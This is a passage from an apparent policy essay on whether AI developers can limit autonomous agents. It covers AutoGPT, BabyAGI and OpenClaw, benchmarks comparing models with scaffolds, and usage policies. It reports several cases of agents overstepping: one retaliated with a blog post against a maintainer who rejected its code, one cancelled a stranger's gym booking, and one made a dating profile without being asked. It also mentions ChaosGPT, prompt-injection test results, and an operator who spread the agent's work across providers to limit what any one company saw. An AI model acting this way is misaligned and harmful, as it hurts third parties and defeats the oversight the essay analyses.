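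Developers are also unusual gatekeepers. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, notes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. A developer that charges by usage, however, earns more the longer an agent runs. Autonomy is also not misconduct in itself. An accountant knows what false accounts are, but an agent that works all night without supervision might be testing software or breaking into a hospital's network. Kraakman took into account the burden that gatekeeping places on innocent third parties, and a blanket limit on long runs would place that burden on everyone who runs a harmless job overnight.

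The history of file sharing gives a reason to doubt premise 5. In 2005, the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company whose software let people swap copyrighted music and films. According to Zittrain, the ruling had no practical impact on the distribution and use of such software, and the newest networks often had no central service to shut down. Open-weight models similarly have no gatekeeper once people have downloaded them. The comparison is imperfect, because a few programmers can write a file-sharing program, while a company has to spend a great deal of money to train each new generation of competitive models. That company can still act as a gatekeeper until it publishes the weights.

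## Agents built by outsiders, from AutoGPT to OpenClaw

Hobbyists have twice put a frontier developer's model in a loop and let it act with little supervision. In spring 2023, AutoGPT and BabyAGI did this with OpenAI's GPT-4. In early 2026, OpenClaw did it with newer models, mostly Claude, and connected them to people's email, calendars and messages. None of these programs came from a company that trains models, so they are a good test of whether outsiders need a developer's consent to make its model autonomous.

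### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

According to Belcic's *What is AutoGPT?*, Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the games and software company Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT on March 30, 2023. GPT-4 had come out two weeks earlier. The user typed in a goal, and AutoGPT sent it to the model with a list of available commands, such as searching the web or writing to a file. The model replied with its reasoning, a plan and the next command. AutoGPT ran the command, saved the result and prompted the model again. If the goal was to compare running shoes, the model would generate the searching, reading and summarizing tasks itself.

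By default, a person approved each of AutoGPT's commands. According to the instructions on PyPI, a public library of Python software, users could type "y" to authorize one command, "y -N" to authorize the next N, or "n" to quit. They could also reply with feedback. Adding one word to the command line started the program in "continuous" mode, which turned approvals off. On Feng and colleagues' scale, this moved the user from approver to observer.

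Yohei Nakajima, a partner at the investment fund Untapped Capital, published BabyAGI four days after AutoGPT came out. It was about 100 lines of Python, according to noze's *BabyAGI*. Fortune (2023) reported that Nakajima was mainly an investor, was new to the code-sharing site GitHub, and was surprised when other people started running the program. A discussion on GitHub and part of a prompt preserved on Scrapbox, a note-sharing site, explain the loop:

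1. The program took the first task from a list.
2. It sent the task to GPT-4 with the results of earlier tasks, which the prompt told the model to take into account.
3. It stored the answer in Pinecone, an online database.
4. It asked the model to suggest new tasks in light of the answer, and to put the list in order of priority.
5. It went back to the first step.

The user supplied only the objective and perhaps a first task. The database served as the agent's memory. Belcic and Stryker explain in *What is BabyAGI?* that the database stored each result as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that the program could later retrieve the results most relevant to a new task.

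Nakajima's original version could choose tasks quite freely but couldn't carry them out. If the task was to email ten suppliers, the model only wrote text about emailing them, and the program stored that text as the result. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* says that the agent can "pretend to execute tasks". Other programmers, including LangChain's team, soon wrote versions that could act. The guide also says that users can easily switch to a different model provider. So even in 2023 the scaffold wasn't tied to OpenAI, although nobody else was then selling a model as good as GPT-4.

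Both programs became famous within weeks. AutoGPT has since collected 178,271 stars and 45,958 forks on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms' *AutoGPT*. A star is a bookmark and a fork is a copy of the code, so these figures are better evidence of curiosity than of use.

AutoGPT didn't check whether a goal was a good one. Its description, preserved in GitLink's *AutoGPT*, said it would pursue "whatever goal you set". In April 2023, an anonymous user gave it a list of goals that included destroying humanity, named the agent ChaosGPT, and ran it in continuous mode, which turned off approvals. It searched the web for nuclear weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but got no further. This is weak evidence about how dangerous agents were at the time, but it shows that at least one person will choose a terrible goal and turn off approvals if the software allows it.

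### Why the 2023 agents got little done

The programs could gather information from the web and write short reports or simple code. ETCentric's *Auto-GPT Generates Social Sizzle, Ushers in Era of AI Agents* (2023) described AutoGPT as doing with one request what would take several prompts in ChatGPT. These abilities were useful but fell far short of running a business, which is what Nakajima had in mind when he started.

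These agents often got stuck in loops. BabyAGI had no reliable test for when it was finished, because every answer could lead to more tasks. AutoGPT often repeated searches, partly because it lost track of the ones it had already done. The standard version of GPT-4 could process only about 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 words) at once, so the early part of a long job no longer fit in the prompt. The agent then had to rely on whatever its memory store retrieved.

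OpenAI initially charged 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of input for GPT-4, so a step that filled the prompt cost about 24 cents. Fifty such steps cost $12, even if the agent spent most of them repeating itself. DemandSphere's *BabyAGI*, the company's account of trying the program, warned readers to set usage limits with both OpenAI and Pinecone before running it.

Mistakes also add up over a long job. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the job, then its chance of completing a 20-step job is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%.

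The result is very sensitive to *p*. An agent that gets 95% of steps right has an even chance of completing a job of about 13 steps. At 99%, it has an even chance of completing a job of about 69 steps. A modest improvement in the model can therefore make a useless agent useful, even if nobody changes the loop.

The most doubtful assumption is that one mistake ruins the job, since agents are supposed to react to results. If the agent notices 80% of its mistakes and gets one more try at each of those steps, with the same 95% chance of success, it gets 98.8% of steps right, and its chance of completing all 20 rises from 36% to about 79%. A coding agent can recover from mistakes this way if it runs the tests after each edit. The original BabyAGI had no such chance to recover, because it stored whatever the model wrote and went on to the next task.

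The assumption of independence is also doubtful. The OpenClaw Foundation and several partners tested twelve models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as reconciling receipts with a spreadsheet. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 62.5% of tasks per attempt. If each attempt at every task had an independent 62.5% chance of success, the model would have completed about 95% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 24% all three times. The actual figures were 75.1% and 48.8%. The model seems to complete some tasks reliably and fail others nearly every time, although inconsistent grading may also have affected the results.

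ShellBench compares whole attempts rather than steps, but mistakes within a job probably cluster as well. An agent that misreads the request at the start will get many later steps wrong, while one that reads it correctly may get nearly all of them right. If mistakes do cluster, multiplying the average success rate step by step understates the chance of a perfect run. The 36% figure illustrates why long jobs are hard, but it isn't a reliable forecast of what a particular agent can do.

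### OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had spent 13 years building a company, released the first version of OpenClaw in late November 2025. For a while he called it Clawdbot, a pun on Claude, until Anthropic complained about the trademark.

The main component is the Gateway, a program that runs continuously on the user's computer or a rented server. The user writes to the agent through a messaging app, such as Telegram or Signal. The Gateway then runs the usual loop, sending the model the message along with the agent's instructions and memories. The instructions and memories are text files on the user's machine that the agent can edit. Users can also install "skills", folders of instructions for particular jobs, and anyone can publish one.

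An agent like this becomes more useful as it gets access to more accounts. In an example from the OpenClaw project's blog, a man's brother messages him to ask which iPad he bought for their father. The man tells his agent to deal with it, and it searches his email for the receipt and replies to the brother. Even this small errand requires permission to read his email and send messages in his name.

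The user also chooses the model. According to an early description copied on GitHub, the software worked with any model, but OpenClaw strongly recommended Claude Opus 4.6. OpenClaw said this model handled long inputs well and was better at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in an email or web page. OpenClaw later advised users to choose the strongest recent model available instead. Chinese programmers adapted the software to work with DeepSeek's open-weight models.

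The choice of model affects how autonomous an agent is, even with the same scaffold and permissions. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, one user's account of running OpenClaw on a small computer, reports that Claude took the initiative while OpenAI's Codex kept asking about trivial things, such as whether it could download a model the user had just told it to run. The user suspected this was because OpenClaw's prompts had been developed around Claude. The difference could also come from how Anthropic and OpenAI trained their models, and one person's experience isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

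The evidence that the model matters for safety is stronger. OpenClaw published results from 272,000 attempts to trick agents in 41 scenarios, counting an attack as successful only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. Huxiu's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the project, reports that attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 17-fold difference. A model developer can thus make OpenClaw considerably safer or more dangerous without any control over what its users connect it to.

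OpenClaw spread even faster than AutoGPT, passing its star total in a fraction of the time. Willison (2026) counted 196,000 stars, 10,000 code changes and 600 contributors less than three months after OpenClaw's first version.

### Accidents

The best-documented accident involved Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Low-quality code from agents had been overwhelming the maintainers, so they required every new contribution to involve a human who understood the changes. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted code, and Shambaugh rejected it under that rule, according to a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026).

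The agent then looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and wrote a blog post accusing him of hypocrisy and selfishness, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. It published the post on its own website and linked to it from the rejected submission. The agent later apologized, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*.

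The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but did not protect Shambaugh. According to a copy of Shambaugh's account on Longterm Wiki, the operator also switched between models from several providers, so that no one company saw everything the agent was doing. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why.

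The agent's instructions had also changed over time. They included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The operator, quoted on Hacker News, couldn't say which model had added or altered these lines, but suspected the changes began after connecting the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

It's unclear how much of this the agent did by itself, because the main witness is anonymous and has an interest in blaming the software. Either way, the operator gave the agent a public account, let it publish without approval and didn't keep track of its instructions. Each provider saw at most part of what followed. A provider could more easily have recognized the request to write the post as a problem if it had also seen the rejected code and the instructions that had built up over the previous weeks.

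In August 2026, an Australian man who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class asked an OpenClaw agent to get him in. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, discovered that the gym's booking system let anyone cancel anyone else's reservation. In a message quoted by Willison (2026), it said that it had "tested" this on the person at the top of the list and that its user had already moved up to third. The agent hurt a stranger to advance a harmless goal, without being tricked by an attacker. Better security at the gym would have prevented this, as would a rule requiring approval before the agent changed anything on the website.

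A computer science student found that his agent had created a profile for him on an experimental dating site and was screening matches without his explicit direction. Security researchers at Cisco tested a skill published for OpenClaw and found that it sent data out without the user's knowledge. Dotson (2026) notes in *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* that many early installations also had serious security flaws.

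### How companies and governments responded

OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said OpenClaw would live on in a foundation as an open-source project with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Steinberger had been losing up to $10,000 a month on servers and had also heard from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, according to Fortune (2026). He wrote on his website, steipete.me, that he wanted to build an agent even his mother could use, which he thought would take more work on safety and "access to the very latest models and research".

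Steinberger had just built OpenClaw, the world's most talked-about agent, without working for a developer or needing OpenAI's consent. But he seems to have concluded that he needed a frontier developer to make it much better.

In April, Anthropic stopped letting Claude subscriptions cover use through OpenClaw, although people could still pay for the same models by usage. Huxiu reports that most OpenClaw users had been running Claude, so their costs rose sharply. Steinberger later called it a strategic mistake to tune OpenClaw so closely to the models of a company that became a competitor.

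Other companies wanted agents of their own. In February, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus, but by May Microsoft was testing a product based on it. Tencent and the Chinese AI company Z.ai announced services built on OpenClaw.

China's government responded in March by restricting the use of OpenClaw at banks, state-owned companies and government agencies, citing the risk of leaked and deleted data. Several local governments meanwhile offered support to businesses that built on it. The national restrictions applied to the organizations that would deploy OpenClaw, not to the companies that trained the models. That was probably the only practical approach, because anybody could download the program and choose from dozens of models.

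OpenClaw is past its peak popularity but still active. Huxiu reports that visits to its GitHub page fell from a high of about 28.8 million to under 10 million before version 2.0 came out at the end of August. The project gained 5,900 GitHub stars a day in February and March, but only about 800 a week by late August, when Hermes, a rival open-source agent, was gaining nearly 9,000 a week. Huxiu blames the higher cost of Claude, competition from easier products and OpenClaw's aging design, though it's hard to tell how much each contributed. New stars would have slowed anyway once most interested programmers had already starred the project.

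Still, 933 people contributed to version 2.0, and the foundation put out another release, OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), in October. Version 2.0 is easier to install and has stricter defaults. For example, it blocks a configuration that would expose the agent to the public internet with no login. But users still have to turn on sandboxing for untrusted code themselves. The foundation's choice of defaults probably affects how much freedom most OpenClaw agents have, though any user can change the code.

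### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The basic loop was much the same in both waves, but the models were far better in the second. METR estimates that GPT-4 had a time horizon of a few minutes, compared with nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out the same week as OpenClaw. The newer model could take in about 200,000 tokens at once, 25 times as many as the standard GPT-4, so an agent could work for much longer before it lost track of what it had done. Developers had also begun training models to call tools, whereas AutoGPT had to explain the format in its prompt and relied on GPT-4 to follow it.

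The tools had improved too. The original BabyAGI had none, and AutoGPT mainly had the web and a folder of files. OpenClaw could use the accounts its user had already logged in to, and strangers were writing new skills for it every day. When AutoGPT got stuck in a loop, it mostly wasted its user's money. With these new tools, OpenClaw's mistakes could also affect other people, for example by cancelling someone else's place at the gym.

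Cost was still a problem. The Hugging Face user spent more than $400 on Claude in a week, partly because every new session began by sending the model the agent's memories, instructions and tools. But people will pay that much for an agent that gets things done. Agents still fail often on ShellBench, which requires every part of a task to be right. In a task about planning a dinner, 522 of 531 attempts picked the right restaurant, which would make most people happy, but only 152 passed, mostly because the rest didn't name the files that supported the choice.

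Outsiders could write the loop, connect the tools and turn off approvals without a developer's permission. They needed only an API account, and Nakajima didn't have to be a professional programmer. But they couldn't supply a model capable enough to make the loop useful. The model wasn't the only improvement between the two waves, since OpenClaw was also a better scaffold than AutoGPT. The first wave is good evidence that autonomy without capability doesn't achieve much, and the second that a developer releasing a capable model through an API is, in practice, also supplying it to people who will run it unattended.

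This doesn't mean that developers are powerless. OpenAI let people run AutoGPT, and it sponsored OpenClaw and hired its creator. Anthropic made OpenClaw more expensive to run but kept selling it access to Claude. Neither company tried to cut off everyone who was running an agent without supervision, so neither case shows what would happen if one did.

In spring 2023, GPT-4 had no real equal, so OpenAI could probably have stopped most of the experiments on its own by closing accounts. It had little reason to, because the agents could hardly do anything. By 2026, outsiders' agents were capable enough to cause harm, but a single developer had less power to stop them. OpenClaw's users could switch to another company's model by changing a setting, or run a weaker one on their own computers.

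AutoGPT's continuous mode had been freely available for more than two and a half years when OpenClaw appeared. Any developer that offers a more capable model through an API should expect somebody to run it in an unattended loop almost immediately, however strictly the developer's own products require user approval.

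## How much of an agent's ability comes from the model

OpenClaw got far more done than AutoGPT, but it had both a better model and a better scaffold, so comparing the two doesn't show how much each contributed. Their relative contributions matter to anyone who wants developers to restrain agents. If most of the ability comes from the scaffold, a developer that withholds its best model achieves little, because downstream builders can make up the difference with better code. If most of it comes from the model, those builders have to wait until someone offers them a better one.

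### Two models in two scaffolds

An experimenter can separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's by running an old model and a new one on the same tasks, each in both a simple scaffold and an elaborate one. The difference in performance between the models, averaged over the scaffolds, measures what the new model adds, and the difference between the scaffolds, averaged over the models, measures what the elaborate scaffold adds. The experimenter should also check whether the elaborate scaffold helps one model more than the other, since it may make up for weaknesses that only the old model has.

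*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports scores for a grid of this kind on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer. The old model is GPT-4o (2024) and the new one is Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026). Both scaffolds are fairly simple. One uses ReAct prompting, in which the model writes out its thoughts and actions as ordinary text, and the other uses tool calling.

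| | ReAct | Tool calling | Gain from scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 66.7% | 26.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 73.3% | 20.0 points |
| Gain from model | 13.3 points | 6.7 points | |

On average, the better scaffold adds about 23 points and the newer model adds 10, so the scaffold seems to matter more than twice as much as the model. The newer model gains a little less from the scaffold, but the difference is only one task.

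This result is much weaker than it looks. Each score comes from one attempt at each of 15 tasks, which gives each average a standard error of roughly 12 points, so the model's true effect could easily be zero or 30 points instead of 10. Part of the 23 points attributed to the scaffold also probably comes from developers training their models to make tool calls.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collects published scores for agents that repair software, and in these the model matters more than the scaffold. SWE-agent with extra tools scored 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. Across different scaffolds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6%, while Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.5, scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The older model's best score was therefore almost 20 points below the newer models' worst. The scores come from different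 teams, and newer models may have seen more of the solutions in training, but these factors probably don't explain the whole gap.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Estimates from 2023 attributed more of an agent's ability to what happens after a model's initial training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed tool use, prompting, scaffolding, and methods for choosing among several solutions and for generating data. Researchers had tested these techniques on different tasks, so the results were hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more training compute would produce the same improvement.

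A technique's compute-equivalent gain is how many times more training compute a model would need to reach the same score without the technique. For example, suppose a model scores 40% alone and 55% in a scaffold. If reaching 55% without the scaffold would take ten times the training compute, the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is 10.

Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques for improving a model after its initial training, such as fine-tuning it, or training it a little further, to use a web browser. They ran no experiments of their own, but estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement as each technique. For most techniques the estimate was more than 5 times as much compute, and for some it was more than 20 times. For LATS, a scaffold that has the model explore several possible courses of action, it was about 10 times, according to Gundlach, Brown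 and colleagues, who later studied scaffolds themselves. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues concluded that such improvements might be hard to govern because so many people could make them.

That worry was reasonable in 2023, but the estimates don't show how much outsiders could do without the developer's help. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the developer of a closed model decides who may do it. The measure also doesn't work for some tools. A model without internet access can't read this morning's news however much compute is used to train it, so a search tool's gain on that task can't be expressed as a finite amount of training compute. A scaffold that improved a 2023 model as much as ten times the training compute would have may add very little to a model that already plans and checks its own work.

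### Commercial scaffolds against simple ones

METR usually tests models in two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop. Before each step in Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several others propose actions, and another group rates the proposals. Skeptics suspected that Claude Code and Codex would do much better because Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into them.

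METR (2026) tested whether the software used to run a model as an agent affects its time horizon. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then compared their time horizons with earlier results for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. To see whether any difference could be due to chance, METR recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

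The transcripts suggest why the commercial products didn't do better. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, realized at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. Both products are designed for a person to check in, so an unattended test probably underestimates them. METR also checked whether Claude Code needed more tokens, but quadrupling the budget to 32 million barely changed the result. The comparison covers only two models, but it is good evidence that a model performs about as well in a basic loop as in a polished product on self-contained software tasks.

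A larger experiment had a similar result with even simpler code. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran each of three models in each of three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. Mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold with the 100-line loop, gave the models one tool, a command line, and killed any command that ran for more than 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, added tools for reading, searching and editing files. Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent, 96.0% in Pi and 97.7% in OpenCode. GLM-5.3's score varied by less than a percentage point, while that of Inkling, the weakest model, ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%.

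Overall, the choice of model explained 2.7% of the variance in success and the choice of scaffold 0.3%. Both shares are small because tasks differ greatly in difficulty and because the same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. The models also solved nearly all the tasks, which left little room for a scaffold to help. The 51 hardest tasks are more informative. Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45 of them, depending on the scaffold, and Inkling between 21 and 32. The best scaffold helped Inkling solve 11 more tasks than the worst one did, but that still left it well below Kimi K3's lowest result.

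The scaffold affected token use far more than success. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in three scaffolds on investment-banking work, and similarly found that the choice of scaffold had a modest effect on quality and a substantial one on running time.

### Agentic training

A simple loop is now enough largely because developers have trained models to do things that scaffolds like BabyAGI and AutoGPT used to do. Agentic training, mostly reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools, builds skills such as planning and tool use into the model's weights.

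The developer gives the model a task, such as fixing a bug in a real program, and a set of tools in an isolated environment. The model makes many attempts, and an automatic check, such as a test suite, grades each one. Training then adjusts the weights so that the choices made in successful attempts become more likely. The developer repeats this over many tasks.

Because the grade depends on the final result, training can reinforce any habit that improves that result. If attempts that start with a plan succeed more often, the model will plan more. An attempt in which the model breaks something, notices and repairs it also gets a good grade, so the model learns to recover from mistakes without a scaffold prompting it to try again.

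The results from Dan and colleagues suggest that working habits come from the model. GLM-5.3 spent at least 30% of its time testing, building and checking code in every scaffold, while Inkling spent 42% to 51% of its time reading and searching. Running tests after the last edit roughly doubled the odds of solving a task. METR's evidence on planning is more mixed. In preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better in Triframe than in ReAct, but Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct, so Triframe's extra steps for comparing actions seem not to have helped Opus 4.5.

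This kind of training works best when a program can check the answer. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautioned that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. Scaffolds may therefore still have more to contribute in work like negotiating or planning an event, where nobody has a reliable automatic test of success.

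Agentic training requires access to the weights, so the developer controls it for a closed model, while anyone with enough computing power can do it to an open-weight model. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that developers may gain a further advantage by designing the model and the scaffold together, though their data can't establish this. Anthropic, for example, can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust each to suit the other, which an outside builder can't do. METR found that Opus 4.5 was about as likely to do better with ReAct as with Claude Code, which is some evidence that the advantage was small, at least for that model.

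### METR's time horizons

The fastest growth in ability has also come with simple scaffolds. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon and timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks to measure it. Agents then attempt the same tasks, now six times each, and METR fits a curve that predicts success from the human time *t*:

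P(success) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*a* − *b* log *t*)</sup>)

The values *a* and *b* describe the agent. Its time horizon is the task length *t* at which its chance of success is 50%, which occurs where log *t* = *a*/*b*. Its chance of success on individual tasks of that length can be far from 50%. In an example from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

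Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post, attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that training took up a sizable share of compute spending, but the slowdown hasn't appeared yet.

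METR chooses a suitable scaffold for each model, so better scaffolds may account for a little of the growth in time horizons. But the ReAct loop dates from 2022, and METR found no clear gain from the commercial alternatives. Nearly all of the growth must therefore come from the models. At the current rate, waiting less than four months for a better model would bring the same gain as a scaffold that doubled a model's time horizon.

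The rate of growth is better established than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the new tasks have the same problem, a measured horizon of 27 hours could really be anywhere from 12 to 62. The human times for long tasks are particularly uncertain because paying people to do them is expensive. In its January revision, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

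*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but not the recent growth, which has all been on longer tasks.

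### The case for scaffolds

Some experiments show very large scaffold effects. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) highlights some of the largest gaps in those results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent but 34% in the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold, and GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. According to *Mingbird* (2026), a preregistered study by Starace also found gaps of up to 28 points between scaffolds running the same model on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants.

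Gundlach and colleagues used the leaderboard's data on 18 models to compare how much models and scaffolds affected scores. Cost and the choice of benchmark alone explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the scaffold improved the fit more than adding the model did. In extreme cases, switching from the general-purpose scaffold to a specialized one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. The researchers estimate that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving equals roughly two years of progress.

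The effect of scaffolds on scores seriously challenges the view that models supply most of the ability, but much of that effect depends on the baseline. In the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold, the model must write Python code for every action, which seems to suit some models badly, so a good model can score poorly there. GPT-5 in SWE-agent beat Sonnet 4.5 in the general-purpose scaffold, 46% to 34%. But anyone with access to Sonnet 4.5 could put it in SWE-agent too, and would then be well ahead. To make up for a developer's refusal, outsiders would need a scaffold that lifts a weaker model above a stronger one that also has a good scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues think scaffolds are more likely to concentrate the industry than to erode the advantage of expensive models, though they admit this is speculation.

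Memory and a second model that reviews the work may also help. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models followed banking conduct rules in five scaffolds, including one with long memory and one with a reviewer. Average compliance across the models ranged from 87.3% to 92.1% depending on the scaffold, and was highest with the reviewer. One Qwen model ranged from 82.1% to 93.6%. The scaffold also affected DeepSeek's V4 Flash, but had no detectable effect on its successor, V4.1 Flash. Following rules isn't the same as being able to do a job, but the DeepSeek result fits the idea that newer models need less help.

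How much the model contributes also depends on the kind of work. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured whether the same models do best under different scaffolds, with values near 1 meaning close agreement. It found 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, but only 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark. Someone building a browser agent probably has more to gain from a good scaffold than someone building a coding agent.

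Teams of agents are the hardest case to judge, because the usual tests leave out the jobs they would be best at. METR deliberately avoids tasks that people could easily split up, such as searching ten million words for a few facts. Its tasks are also self-contained, so an agent gets no benefit from remembering earlier work. A company with hundreds of agents and a year of notes could get much more from a model than METR's results suggest. For work that splits easily, many copies of a weaker model might even replace a better one, though at extra cost. They seem less likely to do so when each step depends on understanding the previous one, as in tracking down a subtle bug.

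### Ability without permission

METR and Dan and colleagues ran their agents unattended, in test environments where the agents already had the permissions they needed. Their experiments therefore provide a lot of evidence about what an agent can do, but none about who decides what it may do or when a person must approve its actions. If a developer withholds its best model, builders can only partly make up for the lost ability. If it releases the model and asks builders to keep requiring human approval, the model's high time horizon gives the developer no way to make them comply.

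Scaffolds do have some influence on how long agents run, because they affect cost. A user who pays for Kimi K3 by the token can get about twice as many programming tasks done for the same money in Pi as in mini-SWE-agent. An efficient scaffold can make it affordable to run an agent all night, or to run two agents, even if it doesn't make them any smarter.

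## What a developer can see and stop through its API

An agent that uses a model through its developer's API needs a new reply from the developer at every step, so the developer can stop it at any step. Premise 3 of the case for restraint is that developers can use this to detect and limit autonomous use. They have several ways to impose limits, from contracts to training, and each affects a different part of autonomy.

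### Usage policies

A usage policy is part of a contract, so a developer could use it to forbid any permission, require any approval or cap the length of any run. The current policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do much less.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Its main clause on agents is "Agentic use cases must comply with the Usage Policy." Users are responsible for whatever their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* adds examples of forbidden purposes, such as click farming and spamming crisis helplines, but sets no general limit on permissions or running time.

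Anthropic requires human review in eleven areas, including credit, housing, employment and medicine. A "qualified person must meaningfully review" the model's recommendation before it reaches someone who might rely on it, or before anyone carries it out. Some decisions that wholly favor the person concerned are exempt. Where the law allows it, an agent could pay insurance claims without supervision, but a person would have to review any rejection before it took effect. The rules are stricter for machinery that could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and a controller independent of the model must enforce limits on things like speed and force.

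OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". A year earlier, the rule covered "decisions" instead of "actions". The new wording suits agents better, because an agent that transfers money or submits a form may not be deciding anything about anyone.

Similarly, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights "without human supervision in high-risk domains". Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) make customers solely responsible for supervising agents and authorizing their access to data and systems. The same terms contain the clause that comes closest to a general rule about approvals: "You will not automatically bypass any requests for human confirmation." This clause doesn't restrict a scaffold that never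 requests confirmation.

These clauses mostly require a person's approval based on the subject of the work rather than how autonomous the agent is. An agent with full access to a company's code can rewrite it all night without breaking any of these clauses. The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation arguably broke Anthropic's rule against unauthorized access, and its user was responsible even though they hadn't asked for the cancellation. OpenAI's review clause probably wouldn't have applied, since a place in a gym class isn't high-stakes.

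Rules about autonomy itself have come up mainly in dealings with the US military. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, after the company refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI's published contract language bars the military from using the company's system to independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. The clause gives OpenAI a contractual right to object but adds little to the existing rules.

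A policy doesn't stop an agent by itself. A bank's lawyers will probably read it and tell the engineers to comply, but an anonymous hobbyist can ignore it until the developer notices.

### Identity checks and restricted access

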